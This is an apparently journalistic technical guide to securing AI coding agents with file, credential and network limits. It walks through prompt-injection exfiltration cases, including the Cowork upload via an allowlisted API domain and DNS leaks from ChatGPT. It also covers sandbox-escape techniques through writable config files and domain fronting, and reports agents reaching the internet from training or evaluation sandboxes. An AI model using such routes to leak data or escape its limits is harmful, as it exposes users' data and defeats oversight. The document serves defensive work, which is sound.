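| If the sandbox can't do its job | Commands run without it | Codex refuses the command |

The entry for Codex's hooks is a precaution. NVIDIA warns that coding agents' hooks often run outside the sandbox, so a team should assume that Codex's hooks do too until it has tested them.

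The first default to change is the one that lets commands read the whole computer, including SSH keys, cloud credentials and any patient records exported to a downloads folder. With that access, only the network rules prevent a leak, and a single permitted destination may be enough for the data to get out. The default has a practical purpose because compilers and package managers need files from many parts of the disk, but they don't need the user's credentials.

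Anthropic points out that the files Claude reads go to its servers, or to another configured provider, whether or not the agent is isolated in a sandbox. If the agent opens a patient record, the record leaves the company's machine even though no attacker was involved, and only limiting what the agent can read prevents this.

In Claude Code, a rule that stops sandboxed commands from reading a file does not stop the built-in Read tool from opening it. An engineer who has denied access to a credentials file in the sandbox settings may therefore wrongly believe that the agent can't read it. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before the Read tool opens files outside the working folder, but in auto mode, now the default on most plans, it does not ask, according to Anthropic. In Codex, the sandbox covers file operations as well as commands, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*.

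When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again outside. Depending on the mode, a person or an automatic reviewer decides whether to allow this, but in bypass mode the command runs without review. A rule that already allows the command also approves the second attempt. So if a developer has allowed every use of a download tool, the agent can rerun it without any file or network limits.

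Administrators can close this route by setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false. They should also set `failIfUnavailable` to true, which stops Claude Code from starting if the sandbox can't start. Without that setting, a missing Linux package is enough to leave every command unconfined. Administrators should also regularly check `excludedCommands`, which lists tools that always run outside the sandbox. Docker doesn't work in the sandbox, for example, so developers tend to exclude it. If an excluded tool takes its instructions from a project file, the agent can write that file and have the tool act on it with the developer's full access.

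Codex makes all of .git read-only, so even an ordinary commit has to run outside the sandbox. Claude Code lets the agent commit but blocks changes to the parts of .git that can start other programs. Codex's list of protected folders doesn't include editor folders, but a team can add them, as OpenAI does for the .devcontainer folder in an example profile.

### Hiding files that contain secrets

Anthropic gives a short configuration for Claude Code that hides the developer's home folder from sandboxed commands but leaves the project readable:

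```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/"],
      "allowRead": ["."]
    }
  }
}
```

Here `~/` is the home folder and `.` is the project folder. Where the two rules overlap, the one with the narrower path applies. The configuration has to go in the project's settings file, because in the user's personal settings `.` refers to Claude Code's settings folder, and sandboxed commands couldn't read the project.

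The engineer can also cover the Read tool by writing the restriction as a Read deny rule in the permission settings. Anthropic explains that Claude Code applies such a rule to its file tools and merges it into the sandbox's rules. A Read deny rule is therefore better than a sandbox rule for files that no part of the agent should open, such as cloud credentials. A newer setting, `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`, hides home folders and mounted drives from sandboxed commands without requiring a list of paths.

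OpenAI provides an example Codex profile that denies reads across the whole disk, except for the workspace and a minimal set of system folders that common tools need. It also blocks access to the shared temporary folders, where other programs may have left copies of data. The profile is a better starting point than the standard mode for a company with anything sensitive on its developers' machines.

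Neither approach protects secrets inside the project. Developers often keep keys in a file called `.env` next to the code, and the agent normally has full access to that folder. A pattern such as `**/*.env` makes Codex deny access to every file with that ending. But on Linux and Windows, Codex may have to search for matching files before the sandbox starts, and a setting limits how many folder levels it searches, so with a limit of three it would miss a key file on the fourth level.

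A password committed to Git stays in the repository's history even after someone deletes it from the current files, and a rule about .env files won't hide it. The company has to revoke and replace the password. For work that needs only part of a repository, Anthropic suggests copying just the necessary source files into the agent's environment. This is more reliable than listing forbidden files, because any file people overlook is left out by default.

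When the agent only needs to analyse code, the engineer can mount the folder read-only. Claude Cowork also has a mode that permits changes but not deletion. Any program that checks whether a path is inside a permitted folder must first resolve symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. Anthropic warns that otherwise a link inside the folder can lead to a file outside it.

### Giving the agent less powerful credentials

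File rules don't affect environment variables, which a program normally inherits from the process that started it. If a developer sets a cloud key in a terminal and then launches the agent there, every command the agent runs receives the key. Claude Code can remove named variables before each sandboxed command, but Anthropic supplies no built-in list, so it removes only the variables that someone has listed. NVIDIA instead recommends starting the sandbox with few or no credentials and adding those the task needs.

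Codex's cloud version works in two phases. During setup, the environment has network access and the configured secrets, so it can, for example, download private packages. OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent starts, so an injected agent can't steal them. A malicious package could still steal them during setup, because installation scripts run while the secrets are available, so dependencies still need to be checked.

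If a task needs a credential while the agent is working, the credential should grant only the access the task requires, for only as long as needed. If the agent leaks a developer's personal GitHub token that can open 40 private repositories and lasts for a year, the attacker may have months to copy all of them. A token that can read one repository for an hour exposes only code that the agent could see anyway. NVIDIA suggests a credential broker, a service that issues short-lived tokens on demand. Similarly, Claude Cowork gives each session its own restricted token, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's login.

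Narrowing a token's scope usually helps more than shortening its life, because an automated attacker can use a stolen token within seconds, long before it expires. Expiry mainly helps when a token leaks into a log or a saved conversation and somebody finds it later.

Letting the agent use a credential without seeing it is better still. Claude Code can do this by "masking" a secret, so that commands in the sandbox get only a placeholder. When a command sends the placeholder to an approved host, a proxy outside the sandbox replaces it with the real value. If an injected command sends it to an attacker instead, the attacker gets a useless string.

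According to Anthropic, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic to make the replacement, which requires an experimental setting. Each entry should name the hosts that may receive the real value, because otherwise the proxy will usually supply it to every approved host. On macOS, Claude Code can mask a variable but can only block a file. On Linux, Claude Code by default leaves the original file readable if the pattern for finding the secret matches nothing, so an engineer who isn't sure of the file's format should deny access to it instead of masking it.

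Masking a credential prevents its theft but not its misuse. While the session lasts, an agent following injected instructions can still make any request that the real token allows. If the token grants access to a patient database, the agent could download records through the proxy without seeing the token. The credential behind the proxy therefore needs narrow permissions too.

### The Git proxy in Claude Code on the web

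Claude Code on the web, which runs tasks on Anthropic's servers, shows how a proxy can limit use as well as theft. The agent needs to download a private repository and upload its changes, and the usual way to permit this is to put a GitHub token in its environment. Anthropic keeps the token elsewhere. Its *Beyond permission prompts* and product documentation describe the following sequence:

1. The user connects a GitHub account. Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* explains that the credentials stay encrypted on the company's servers and never enter the virtual machine in which the agent works.
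2. Anthropic starts a virtual machine for the task. The Git program inside it has a different credential, made for Anthropic's proxy.
3. The agent finishes some work and runs an ordinary Git command to upload it. The command goes to the proxy instead of directly to GitHub.
4. The proxy checks the special credential and the content of the request. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, this includes the repository and whether the agent is uploading to the branch set for the session.
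5. If the request passes, the proxy attaches the real GitHub token and forwards it.

Suppose a planted instruction tells the agent to copy the company's code to a repository that the attacker owns. GitHub is a permitted service, so a rule that checks only the website's address would allow the copy. The Git proxy would block it because that repository isn't permitted. The proxy would also block an attempt to overwrite the main branch. If the instruction told the agent to send out its Git credential, the attacker would not receive a GitHub token.

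The checks that Anthropic describes would still miss a secret in an ordinary commit to the correct branch. Every colleague and outside contractor with access to the repository could then read the secret, and so could anyone else if the repository is public. A company that uses agents on public repositories should keep all private data out of the agent's environment.

Companies that run agents on their own machines have to build this protection themselves. Anthropic suggests a Git tool that passes the agent's requests to a proxy on the host, which adds the login credential. The agent then needs no GitHub credential of its own, and the proxy doesn't have to decrypt other traffic. The branch and repository checks are also worth copying, because without them a hijacked agent could use the proxy's credential on any repository the credential covers.

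### Why write access can cause a leak

Limiting what an agent can write helps prevent data leaks as well as sabotage. NVIDIA points out that the settings files for Git and the download tool curl can contain web addresses. If an agent can change those files in the developer's home folder, it can redirect sensitive data to an attacker the next time the developer uses the tool. The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex block this by refusing writes outside the workspace.

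Files inside the workspace can be just as dangerous. Pillar Security tested Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity over several months. Its report, *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), describes seven ways past the products' boundaries. In almost every case, the agent only had to write a file that it was allowed to write, which a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran or loaded.

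A project folder contains configuration files that can determine which Python interpreter an editor starts, which helper programs Git calls, and which tasks run when somebody opens the project. Editors and their extensions normally run with the developer's full permissions. If a prompt injection makes the agent change one of these files, the editor may later run the attacker's command with access to any key the developer can use and no network rules, so data can leak even when every limit on the agent's own commands works.

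Other findings had different causes. One sandbox allowed everything its designers had not explicitly blocked, and they had missed some macOS features. In another case, the product treated a command as safe because of its name, although the command's options could make it do harm. Several agents could also reach Docker's background service, which runs outside the sandbox and has wide access to the host.

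Pillar sells software that monitors such handovers between programs, so it benefits if companies worry about them. But the vendors' responses support the findings. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that three vendors released patches, and OpenAI paid Pillar a reward for a serious flaw in Codex. Google lowered the priority of the two Antigravity findings because it considered them hard to exploit. An attacker would need to deceive the user, or the user would have to trust a repository that contained an indirect prompt injection. Because developers regularly download and trust unfamiliar repositories, the second condition protects coding agents less than it may seem to.

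### Keeping written files harmless

Updating the agent fixes the flaws Pillar reported, but the general problem will return with every new editor extension. A company therefore also needs rules that don't depend on a list of known tricks.

The most important limit is to make configuration files read-only for the agent, wherever they are. NVIDIA considers this mandatory and would not let a user approve an exception through the agent. If the settings need to change, a person edits them by hand. This can be inconvenient when the task is to repair the project's build configuration, but such tasks are occasional and a developer can review them separately.

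On Linux, Anthropic's standalone sandbox runtime, which can enclose all of Claude Code, builds its list of protected files once, at launch. Anthropic warns that the list does not cover anything the session creates later, such as a newly downloaded repository, and advises users to review all writable folders after an unattended run.

Another approach is to put the programs that read the agent's files behind the same boundary as the agent. NVIDIA recommends sandboxing the entire editor along with its hooks, MCP servers and other helpers. If the editor then runs a file that the agent has altered, the command still can't access the developer's home folder. A dev container does most of this by having a compatible editor run the project's tools inside Docker. The container must not have access to the host's Docker service, because that would effectively give it access to the host. Agents that need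 to build containers can use Docker Sandboxes, which gives each small virtual machine its own Docker service.

If a virtual machine shares the project folder with the host, the developer's editor can open that folder on the host and run what the agent left there, even though the agent may be unable to touch the host's kernel. It is safer to keep the agent's copy of the project separate and bring changes back only after a review. Anthropic describes an overlay file system that does this on one machine by storing the agent's changes in a separate layer that a person can inspect, apply or discard. The reviewer should check configuration files first, without opening the folder in a normal editor.

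### Settings that load before the user agrees

A repository can also contain dangerous settings before the agent has written anything. Coding agents usually ask whether the user trusts a folder when they first open it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let a repository's code run before the user had answered. In the most direct case, a developer downloaded a repository to review a proposed change, and the repository's settings file defined a hook. According to Anthropic, Claude Code read the settings during start-up and ran the hook before displaying the question.

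The attack did not need prompt injection, because it happened before the model had read anything. A better-trained model or an automatic reviewer would not have stopped it. The command sandbox would not have stopped it either, because hooks run outside the sandbox.

Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent before it reads or runs a project's configuration. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project like a request from the internet. Companies that write their own harness or editor extensions should check whether these load project configuration before the user consents, because the mistake is easy to make and hard to notice in normal use.

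Claude Code's trust check depends on someone being there to answer it. Anthropic says Claude Code skips the check when a script starts it in non-interactive mode. Many scheduled and overnight jobs run this way, and they should start inside a container or virtual machine that encloses the hooks as well as the agent and holds only the credentials the task needs.

Administrators can also stop a repository from weakening the sandbox. According to Anthropic's documentation, when the company's central settings require the sandbox and forbid commands from running outside it, recent versions of Claude Code ignore project settings that loosen the sandbox, though a project can still add restrictions. Developers can still add most exceptions in their personal settings, including commands that run outside the sandbox, so the company should check those files too.

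## Limiting where the agent can send data

A coding agent has to read the code it is working on, so it has private data it could leak even under strict file limits. Egress control limits where that data can go. NVIDIA lists it as a mandatory control, because an attacker who can't make the agent connect to an arbitrary site needs a further exploit to steal data or take over the machine remotely. But some destinations have to stay open, and most of them offer far more functions than the task needs.

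### How an egress proxy works

Claude Code and Codex can both enforce network rules through a proxy, a program that makes connections on behalf of other programs. The sequence is roughly as follows:

1. The sandbox removes every direct route to the network. In Claude Code, Anthropic leaves sandboxed commands a single way out, a local socket connected to the proxy. The proxy runs outside the sandbox, so the commands can't edit its rules.
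2. A command, such as a package installer, asks to connect to a host. On Linux, a relay program called socat carries Claude Code's requests to the proxy.
3. The proxy compares the host's name with a list of permitted domains and a list of denied ones. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a deny rule in Codex always overrides an allow rule.
4. The proxy can also look up the host's numerical address and check that. Codex refuses a name that leads to the developer's own machine or to a private network, even if the name is on the allowlist.
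5. If the host passes, the proxy connects to it. If the host is on neither list, the proxy refuses the connection or asks for approval.

Claude Code normally prompts the user for permission when the agent requests access to a new domain. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes the `allowManagedDomainsOnly` setting, which refuses these requests automatically. Overnight runs need automatic refusal because the agent may otherwise wait until morning for someone to answer the prompt.

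Claude Code also lets the user approve a domain permanently. NVIDIA advises against storing approvals, because an attacker can later use a permission that the user granted for a good reason.

Small configuration details can change where the agent can connect. In Codex, `*.example.com` covers api.example.com but not example.com, while `**.example.com` covers both. Codex also has separate switches for network access and the proxy. If a developer turns on network access but forgets the proxy, commands can connect to anything. Turning on only the proxy has no effect, because the network stays off.

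An engineer also has to know which tools the list covers. Claude Code's sandbox list applies to shell commands, while separate permission rules apply to its built-in WebFetch tool. Blocking a domain for one may leave it reachable through the other.

### What the proxy can read

Most web traffic is encrypted with TLS. A proxy that doesn't decrypt it can read the host name, the port number and the server name that the client normally sends at the start of the connection. It can't read the page address, the account credentials or the content. Claude Code's built-in proxy works this way by default and decides whether to allow a connection based on the host name that the client supplies.

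Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox might reach an unlisted host through domain fronting, in which the client names a permitted host when it opens the connection and a different one inside the encrypted request. This can work when one provider serves both sites.

A decrypting proxy presents its own certificate in place of the site's, and the engineer configures the sandbox to trust that certificate. The proxy reads each request, applies its rules and opens a second encrypted connection to the real site. Claude Code supports a custom proxy for this purpose.

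| What a rule might depend on | Without decryption | With decryption |
|---|---|---|
| The destination | The host name supplied by the client | The host name inside the request as well |
| Whether the request reads or uploads | Hidden | Visible |
| The page or repository | Hidden | Visible |
| The account that the request uses | Hidden | Usually visible from the credentials |
| Whether the content includes a known secret | Hidden | Searchable, though encoding may disguise it |

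According to Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Network Proxy*, Codex's "limited" network mode permits only the web methods meant for reading. To enforce this limit on an encrypted connection, the proxy must decrypt the traffic to identify the method the client is using.

Decrypting traffic at the proxy breaks some programs that accept only a specific certificate. It also exposes passwords and file contents to the proxy in readable form, so a bug in the proxy or careless logging can leak them.

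Even the simpler kind of proxy can contain serious mistakes. VPN Central's *Claude Code sandbox bypass could expose credentials and source code* reports that in Claude Code versions 2.0.24 to 2.1.89, the filter could approve a host name that appeared to match a permitted domain while the operating system connected to a different host. Anthropic says the hypervisor, gVisor and seccomp have been dependable across its products, and that its own allowlist proxy was the part that failed. A company that needs decryption should therefore prefer established proxy software to writing its own.

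### The Cowork upload incident

The failure Anthropic had in mind came from a domain that was on the allowlist for a good reason, and it involved no trick with host names.

In October 2025, Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* described a weakness in the code-running feature of Anthropic's chat product. The default network setting, "Package managers only", also allowed connections to api.anthropic.com, the address that programs use to call Claude. That service can store files too, so a planted instruction could make Claude upload a user's data to the attacker's account using the attacker's API key.

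Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, then said five days later that it should have accepted the report. As a fix, Embrace The Red had suggested letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

The weakness was still there in January 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Cowork. Two days after the release, PromptArmor published what Willison (2026) called a "creative workaround" for Cowork's network limits. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a demonstration with these steps:

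1. A user gave Cowork access to a folder of confidential property documents.
2. The user uploaded a document, supposedly a guide to analysing such files, that contained hidden instructions and the attacker's key for Anthropic's service.
3. The user asked Cowork to analyse the folder, and the agent read the document and followed the instructions.
4. The agent uploaded a loan estimate to api.anthropic.com with the attacker's key. Cowork's proxy checked the destination, found it on the allowlist and let the upload through. Nobody had to approve anything.
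5. The attacker could then open the file, which contained financial figures and parts of social security numbers, from their own account.

The demonstration used Claude Haiku, a small model. PromptArmor also got the more resistant Opus 4.5 to upload customer records. In that test, which was closer to coding work, the user was developing a tool and supplied a malicious integration guide.

Cowork doesn't work without api.anthropic.com, so Anthropic could not remove the domain. It added a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to the domain and passes a request only if it carries the token issued to that session, so a request with the attacker's key fails. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the caller's behalf.

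Anthropic put the check in the virtual machine because its servers couldn't distinguish the theft from an account holder uploading a file to their own account. But malicious code that took full control of the virtual machine might be able to get around a proxy running there.

Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", meaning it permits every function that anyone can reach through the domain. An engineer can check each entry by asking whether a stranger with an account on the same service could receive data through it. A stranger usually could if the domain is a file store, a code host or a public package registry. The engineer can then look for a narrower address, add a check on the account, or leave the domain out.

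Most coding agents don't need the exception that Cowork needed. If the harness runs outside the sandbox, it can call the model's provider from there, and the provider's domain doesn't have to be on the list of domains that the agent's commands can reach. When the whole agent runs inside a container or virtual machine, the sandbox has to allow the provider's domain, and requests to it should go through a check like Cowork's.

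### When the user pastes in the attack

Cowork's check works because the attacker and the user have different accounts. In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, the user had pasted in the attacker's prompt, so the request seemed to come from the user. Claude Code sent out the cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the figure measures how reliable that prompt was, not how often phishing succeeds in general.

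Most of the defences against indirect injection had nothing suspicious to detect. Injection probes had only an ordinary credentials file to inspect, and a permission prompt would have gone to the employee who had just agreed to run the task. Anthropic says a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same thing.

An automatic reviewer is a partial exception. The one in Codex refuses actions it rates as a critical risk, which might include sending cloud credentials to an unknown address. But it would have to rate the upload correctly even when the user seems to want it.

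File and network limits apply regardless of anyone's intent. Both are worth having because each covers a gap in the other. A network rule fails if the attacker uses an account on a permitted service, as in the Cowork case, and a file rule can't protect data that the agent needs for its work.

After the exercise, Anthropic staff shared the prompt that had worked in Slack, and somebody pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack. The team added a distinctive marker to the discussion so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. Companies that collect examples of attacks should store them where their agents can't read them.

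### Routes that a list of web domains misses

A sandbox that blocks every web connection can still leak data through the Domain Name System (DNS), which programs use to find a site's numerical address before connecting to it. The local DNS server may pass the lookup along to a server run by the domain's owner, who then sees the name the program asked about. That name can itself contain data.

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes such a leak in the environment where ChatGPT runs code. OpenAI had blocked direct internet access but left DNS working. Check Point built a custom "personal doctor" version of ChatGPT and gave it a patient's lab results. The attacker's server received the patient's identity and the model's medical assessment. The user saw no warning, and when asked, ChatGPT said it hadn't sent the data anywhere.

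The channel worked in both directions, so Check Point could also use it to run commands in the environment. According to Check Point, the model treated the environment as unable to send data out, so it didn't handle the lookups as an external transfer. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself and finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026.

In 2025, Claude Code let the agent run several network diagnostic commands without approval, even though their DNS lookups could leak data. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* proposed removing them from the list of automatically approved commands. An agent may also use DNS to get data out without an attacker's involvement. Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, cites an OpenAI report from September about a research agent that used DNS to reach an outside chatbot from a training sandbox.

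NVIDIA recommends that sandboxes use only designated, trusted DNS servers. This helps, but a trusted server may still pass an unfamiliar name to the domain's owner, which is how the ChatGPT leak worked. Giving the sandbox no DNS at all is safer. The proxy can then check each name against the allowlist before looking it up.

**Package registries.** Builds need registries, so they are often the first entries on an allowlist. Some registries fetch material from other hosts on request. Ghosh's example is the public Go package proxy, which contacts whatever host the package's name specifies. A request to this permitted service can carry private data to a host that isn't permitted. Public registries may also accept uploads from anyone with an account, like the file store in the Cowork incident.

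An internal package service can also leak data if several environments share it. In September 2026, Check Point Research reported that code environments belonging to different ChatGPT accounts could exchange messages through a shared package service. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* describes a demonstration in which ChatGPT answered the victim's ordinary question while retrieving data from the victim's Gmail account and sending it to the attacker.

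Anthropic warns about allowing broad domains such as github.com, where an attacker can have a repository too. A proxy that checks the repository and branch, like the one in Claude Code on the web, is much safer than one that checks only the general type of address. The open-source tool deer decrypts GitHub traffic and allows only certain paths, which blocks many of the site's functions. But one of those paths covers repositories in general, so the rule doesn't confine the agent to one repository.

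**Requests that look read-only.** Fetching a page sends its address to the server, and the address can contain data. Blocking uploads therefore doesn't stop leaks to a server the attacker controls or can monitor. Shared sites carry the same risk. Vulners' *Claude Code* describes a flaw in Claude Code's WebFetch tool, which was pre-approved for all of huggingface.co, where anyone can publish AI models. The agent could fetch pages from an attacker's repository there without a permission prompt, and those requests could leak data. Codex's limited mode helps prevent changes to a remote service, but it shouldn't be the main defence against data theft.

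### Tracekit Box, a sandbox with no network card

Tracekit Box, an open-source system, closes several of these routes by running each job in a small Firecracker virtual machine without a network card. Programs inside can't make DNS queries and can only pass web requests through a channel to a proxy on the host.

If a requested host is on the allowlist, the proxy looks up its address. It refuses private addresses and the special addresses where cloud machines get information about themselves, which can include credentials. It then asks a separate program, the signer, to allow or refuse the connection and sign a record of the decision. If the requested host is not on the list, the signer and a person on the host machine must both approve it before the proxy looks up its address. The person has two minutes to answer.

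The proxy connects only to the address it has checked, because a domain's owner can change the address between the check and the connection, a trick called DNS rebinding. OpenAI says Codex's own check reduces this risk but does not eliminate it, and recommends further controls at a lower level of the network if hostile DNS is a concern.

Tracekit Box passed all 13 of its end-to-end checks on real hardware. The checks included refusing the cloud address, holding back a request to an unlisted site and still installing a Python package from a permitted registry. But the checks were scripted, and Ghosh has not yet tried a capable agent instructed to get out, or measured how much the proxy slows a job down.

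Automated testing with malformed input also found nine bugs, six of them in the proxy. The most serious could have sent a credential to a site other than the one in the signed record. Ghosh fixed all nine, but the number is another reason to be careful with new proxy code.

The design supports only ordinary web traffic, so Git over SSH and anything else that uses another protocol will fail. By default, the proxy decrypts traffic only to hosts for which it holds a credential, so it can't tell what the agent sends to other encrypted hosts on the allowlist. Ghosh also says that a permitted host may forward data elsewhere. A company therefore still has to keep the allowlist short.

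### A network policy for a typical project

OpenAI (2026), in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, published part of the policy that it applies to its own staff. It permits expected destinations, blocks some that it never wants Codex to reach, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Without the comments, the network settings are:

```toml
allowed_web_search_modes = ["cached"]

[experimental_network]
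enabled = true
allow_local_binding = true
denied_domains = ["pastebin.com"]
allowed_domains = ["login.microsoftonline.com", "*.openai.com"]
```

These lines go in a requirements file that users can't override. Pastebin, a site for sharing text publicly, needs its own deny rule because OpenAI's policy for Codex allows unlisted domains to be approved. The rule prevents a tired developer or a mistaken reviewer from approving Pastebin.

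Other companies shouldn't copy these settings unchanged. The entry `*.openai.com` includes OpenAI's API, which accepts requests from anyone with an API key, so in principle it raises the same problem as api.anthropic.com did in Cowork. OpenAI restricts Codex's login to the company's own workspace, but that might not stop a command from using somebody else's key. The `allow_local_binding` setting is also broad. OpenAI advises turning it on only for wide access to local and private addresses, and otherwise listing the exact addresses a command needs.

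Suppose a company has a private package mirror at the internal address 10.0.0.12 and a Git proxy at 10.0.0.13. By Codex's documented rules, a stricter version would be:

```toml
allowed_web_search_modes = ["cached"]

[experimental_network]
enabled = true
allow_local_binding = false
denied_domains = ["**.pastebin.com"]
allowed_domains = ["10.0.0.12", "10.0.0.13", "localhost"]
```

The list uses numerical addresses because Codex would block an internal host name even if it were listed. The mirror and the Git proxy need certificates that work with those addresses. Network access also has to be turned on in the sandbox settings, since these requirements don't enable it. For an unattended run, the team can set the approval policy to `never`, so that Codex works within the limits without asking for more access.

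Every rule will interrupt some legitimate work, so the team should decide in advance how to get that work running again. Otherwise, developers will probably ask for full network access the first time a build fails.

| Rule | Work it breaks | How to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Packages come only from a private mirror, which the agent can't write to | Installing a missing package or version; installers that download extra files from other sites | A person or a scanning job outside the sandbox adds the package; the team puts the extra files in the agent's image |
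| The Git proxy permits one repository and one branch | Fetching code from other repositories; merging; publishing a release | Allow read-only access to named repositories, or put shared code in the mirror; a person merges and publishes |
| Web search uses a cache | Reading very recent pages or ones that the cache lacks | A person saves the page in the project, or a separate agent without private data reads it |
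| Paste sites and public file-sharing sites are denied | Sharing a log to get help with an error | A person checks the log and attaches it to an internal ticket |
| Private addresses are blocked, apart from exact exceptions | Using a test database or a staging server | List the exact address of a test service that holds no real records |
| The proxy refuses all other hosts | Tests that call an outside service | Simulate the service, or list its exact host and check which account the request uses |
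| The proxy logs every decision | Sending Codex's logs to a central collector while the network is off | Run a collector on the same machine, or permit the collector's exact address |

The team can avoid many package problems by installing dependencies before the agent starts, as Codex's cloud version does. The agent can then work offline until it needs something that wasn't installed.

The package mirror also needs network restrictions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI models under evaluation got onto the internet that year through an internal package service that had internet access. OpenAI has since added network controls meant to ensure that compromising one supporting service isn't enough to reach the internet. A company can apply the same principle by having a separate job download and check packages, and giving the server that agents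 contact no route to the internet.

Cached search is the easiest rule to accept because it interferes little with most coding tasks. Codex uses it by default and returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains, so the page's owner doesn't receive a request from the agent. Cached search also reduces the agent's exposure to newly planted text, but OpenAI still advises treating the results as untrusted. If Codex runs with full access, its default changes to live search, so administrators should enforce cached search centrally.

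A separate browsing agent can do research so that the coding agent doesn't need live web access for it, but the browsing agent's summary may contain an instruction planted in a page. Anthropic warns that systems sometimes trust such a summary more than the original page because the summary came from one of their own agents. The coding agent should treat the summary like any other outside text.

Codex can record each connection that its network proxy allows or refuses, along with the user's request and tool results. OpenAI uses these records to investigate alerts and to see how often the network rules block work and where they need adjusting. A team can do the same during the first weeks, allowing exact hosts only when developers need them, though the rules take time to maintain.

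The logs may contain source code and personal data, so access to them should be limited. OpenAI records the text of prompts for its own staff, but in its documentation it tells customers to leave prompt logging off unless their policies permit it. Even a complete log may not reveal a leak through a permitted host. If the proxy doesn't decrypt the traffic, a stolen file may look the same in the log as an ordinary upload.

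## Deciding which actions need approval, and from whom

File and network limits determine most of what a coding agent may do, but some actions, such as pushing to a shared repository, contacting a new host or using a live credential, are harmless in one task and harmful in another. A company can leave these decisions to a person, write fixed rules in advance, or use an automatic reviewer. Tests published in 2026 suggest that people miss most dangerous commands when they have to approve many small steps, and that automatic reviewers miss most unauthorized actions without a description of what the task permits.

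### Asking a person

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) explains that a developer answering a permission prompt has to judge what the operation will do and whether it fits the task. Most prompts make this hard because they show only a raw command on one line, a format that *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ranks as less informative than file previews and written plans. For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine but permits whatever the script contains (*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 2026). The same paper found that user review was a factor in 105 of 290 incident reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking.

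Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts when Anthropic first described auto mode, and 97% by August 2026. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents and only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they read plans more closely.

Anthropic tested this by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew it was an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, but the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

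The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands, and testers caught six of them. Asking a tester to confirm every command that auto mode allowed would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

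Anthropic sells the product that did best in this comparison, and the testers were not working on their own code. A developer who knows which database holds real patient records might notice a command that a hired tester would approve. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the fastest to click, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in this study. Still, 13.6% is very low for commands that were clearly dangerous.

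Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

Independent research also finds that developers approve actions without much attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not, so teaching staff about the danger may not be enough. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so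 the percentage may not hold for developers in general.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource. In its hypothetical example, a developer carefully reads five approval prompts from one safeguard but clicks through hundreds from another, including a malicious request near the end. Adding prompts for minor actions may therefore lead developers to review serious actions less carefully.

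### Writing rules in advance

Fixed rules aren't subject to fatigue or to persuasion by an attacker. In Claude Code, deny rules block an action, ask rules send it to a person, and allow rules let it run. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that Claude Code checks these rules before the automatic reviewer, and that deny rules apply even in bypass mode. A user-installed extension can still approve some calls that deny rules would otherwise block.

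Most approval rules match the text of a command, so they can miss the same command written another way. Anthropic warns that an ask rule for commands beginning with `git push` doesn't match a push with an option placed before `push`. A hook that inspects the whole command is more reliable, and a Git proxy is better still, because it checks the request that leaves the sandbox.

Allow rules tend to become too broad. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to pre-approve shell commands. Many of these rules covered a whole interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with no checks.

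Claude Code suspends the broadest allow rules while auto mode is on. Narrower rules still apply, so a command that matches one can skip the reviewer even if it contains a harmful argument. Setting `autoMode.classifyAllShell` to true suspends all allow rules for shell commands, but adds a short wait for each command that only a rule would have approved.

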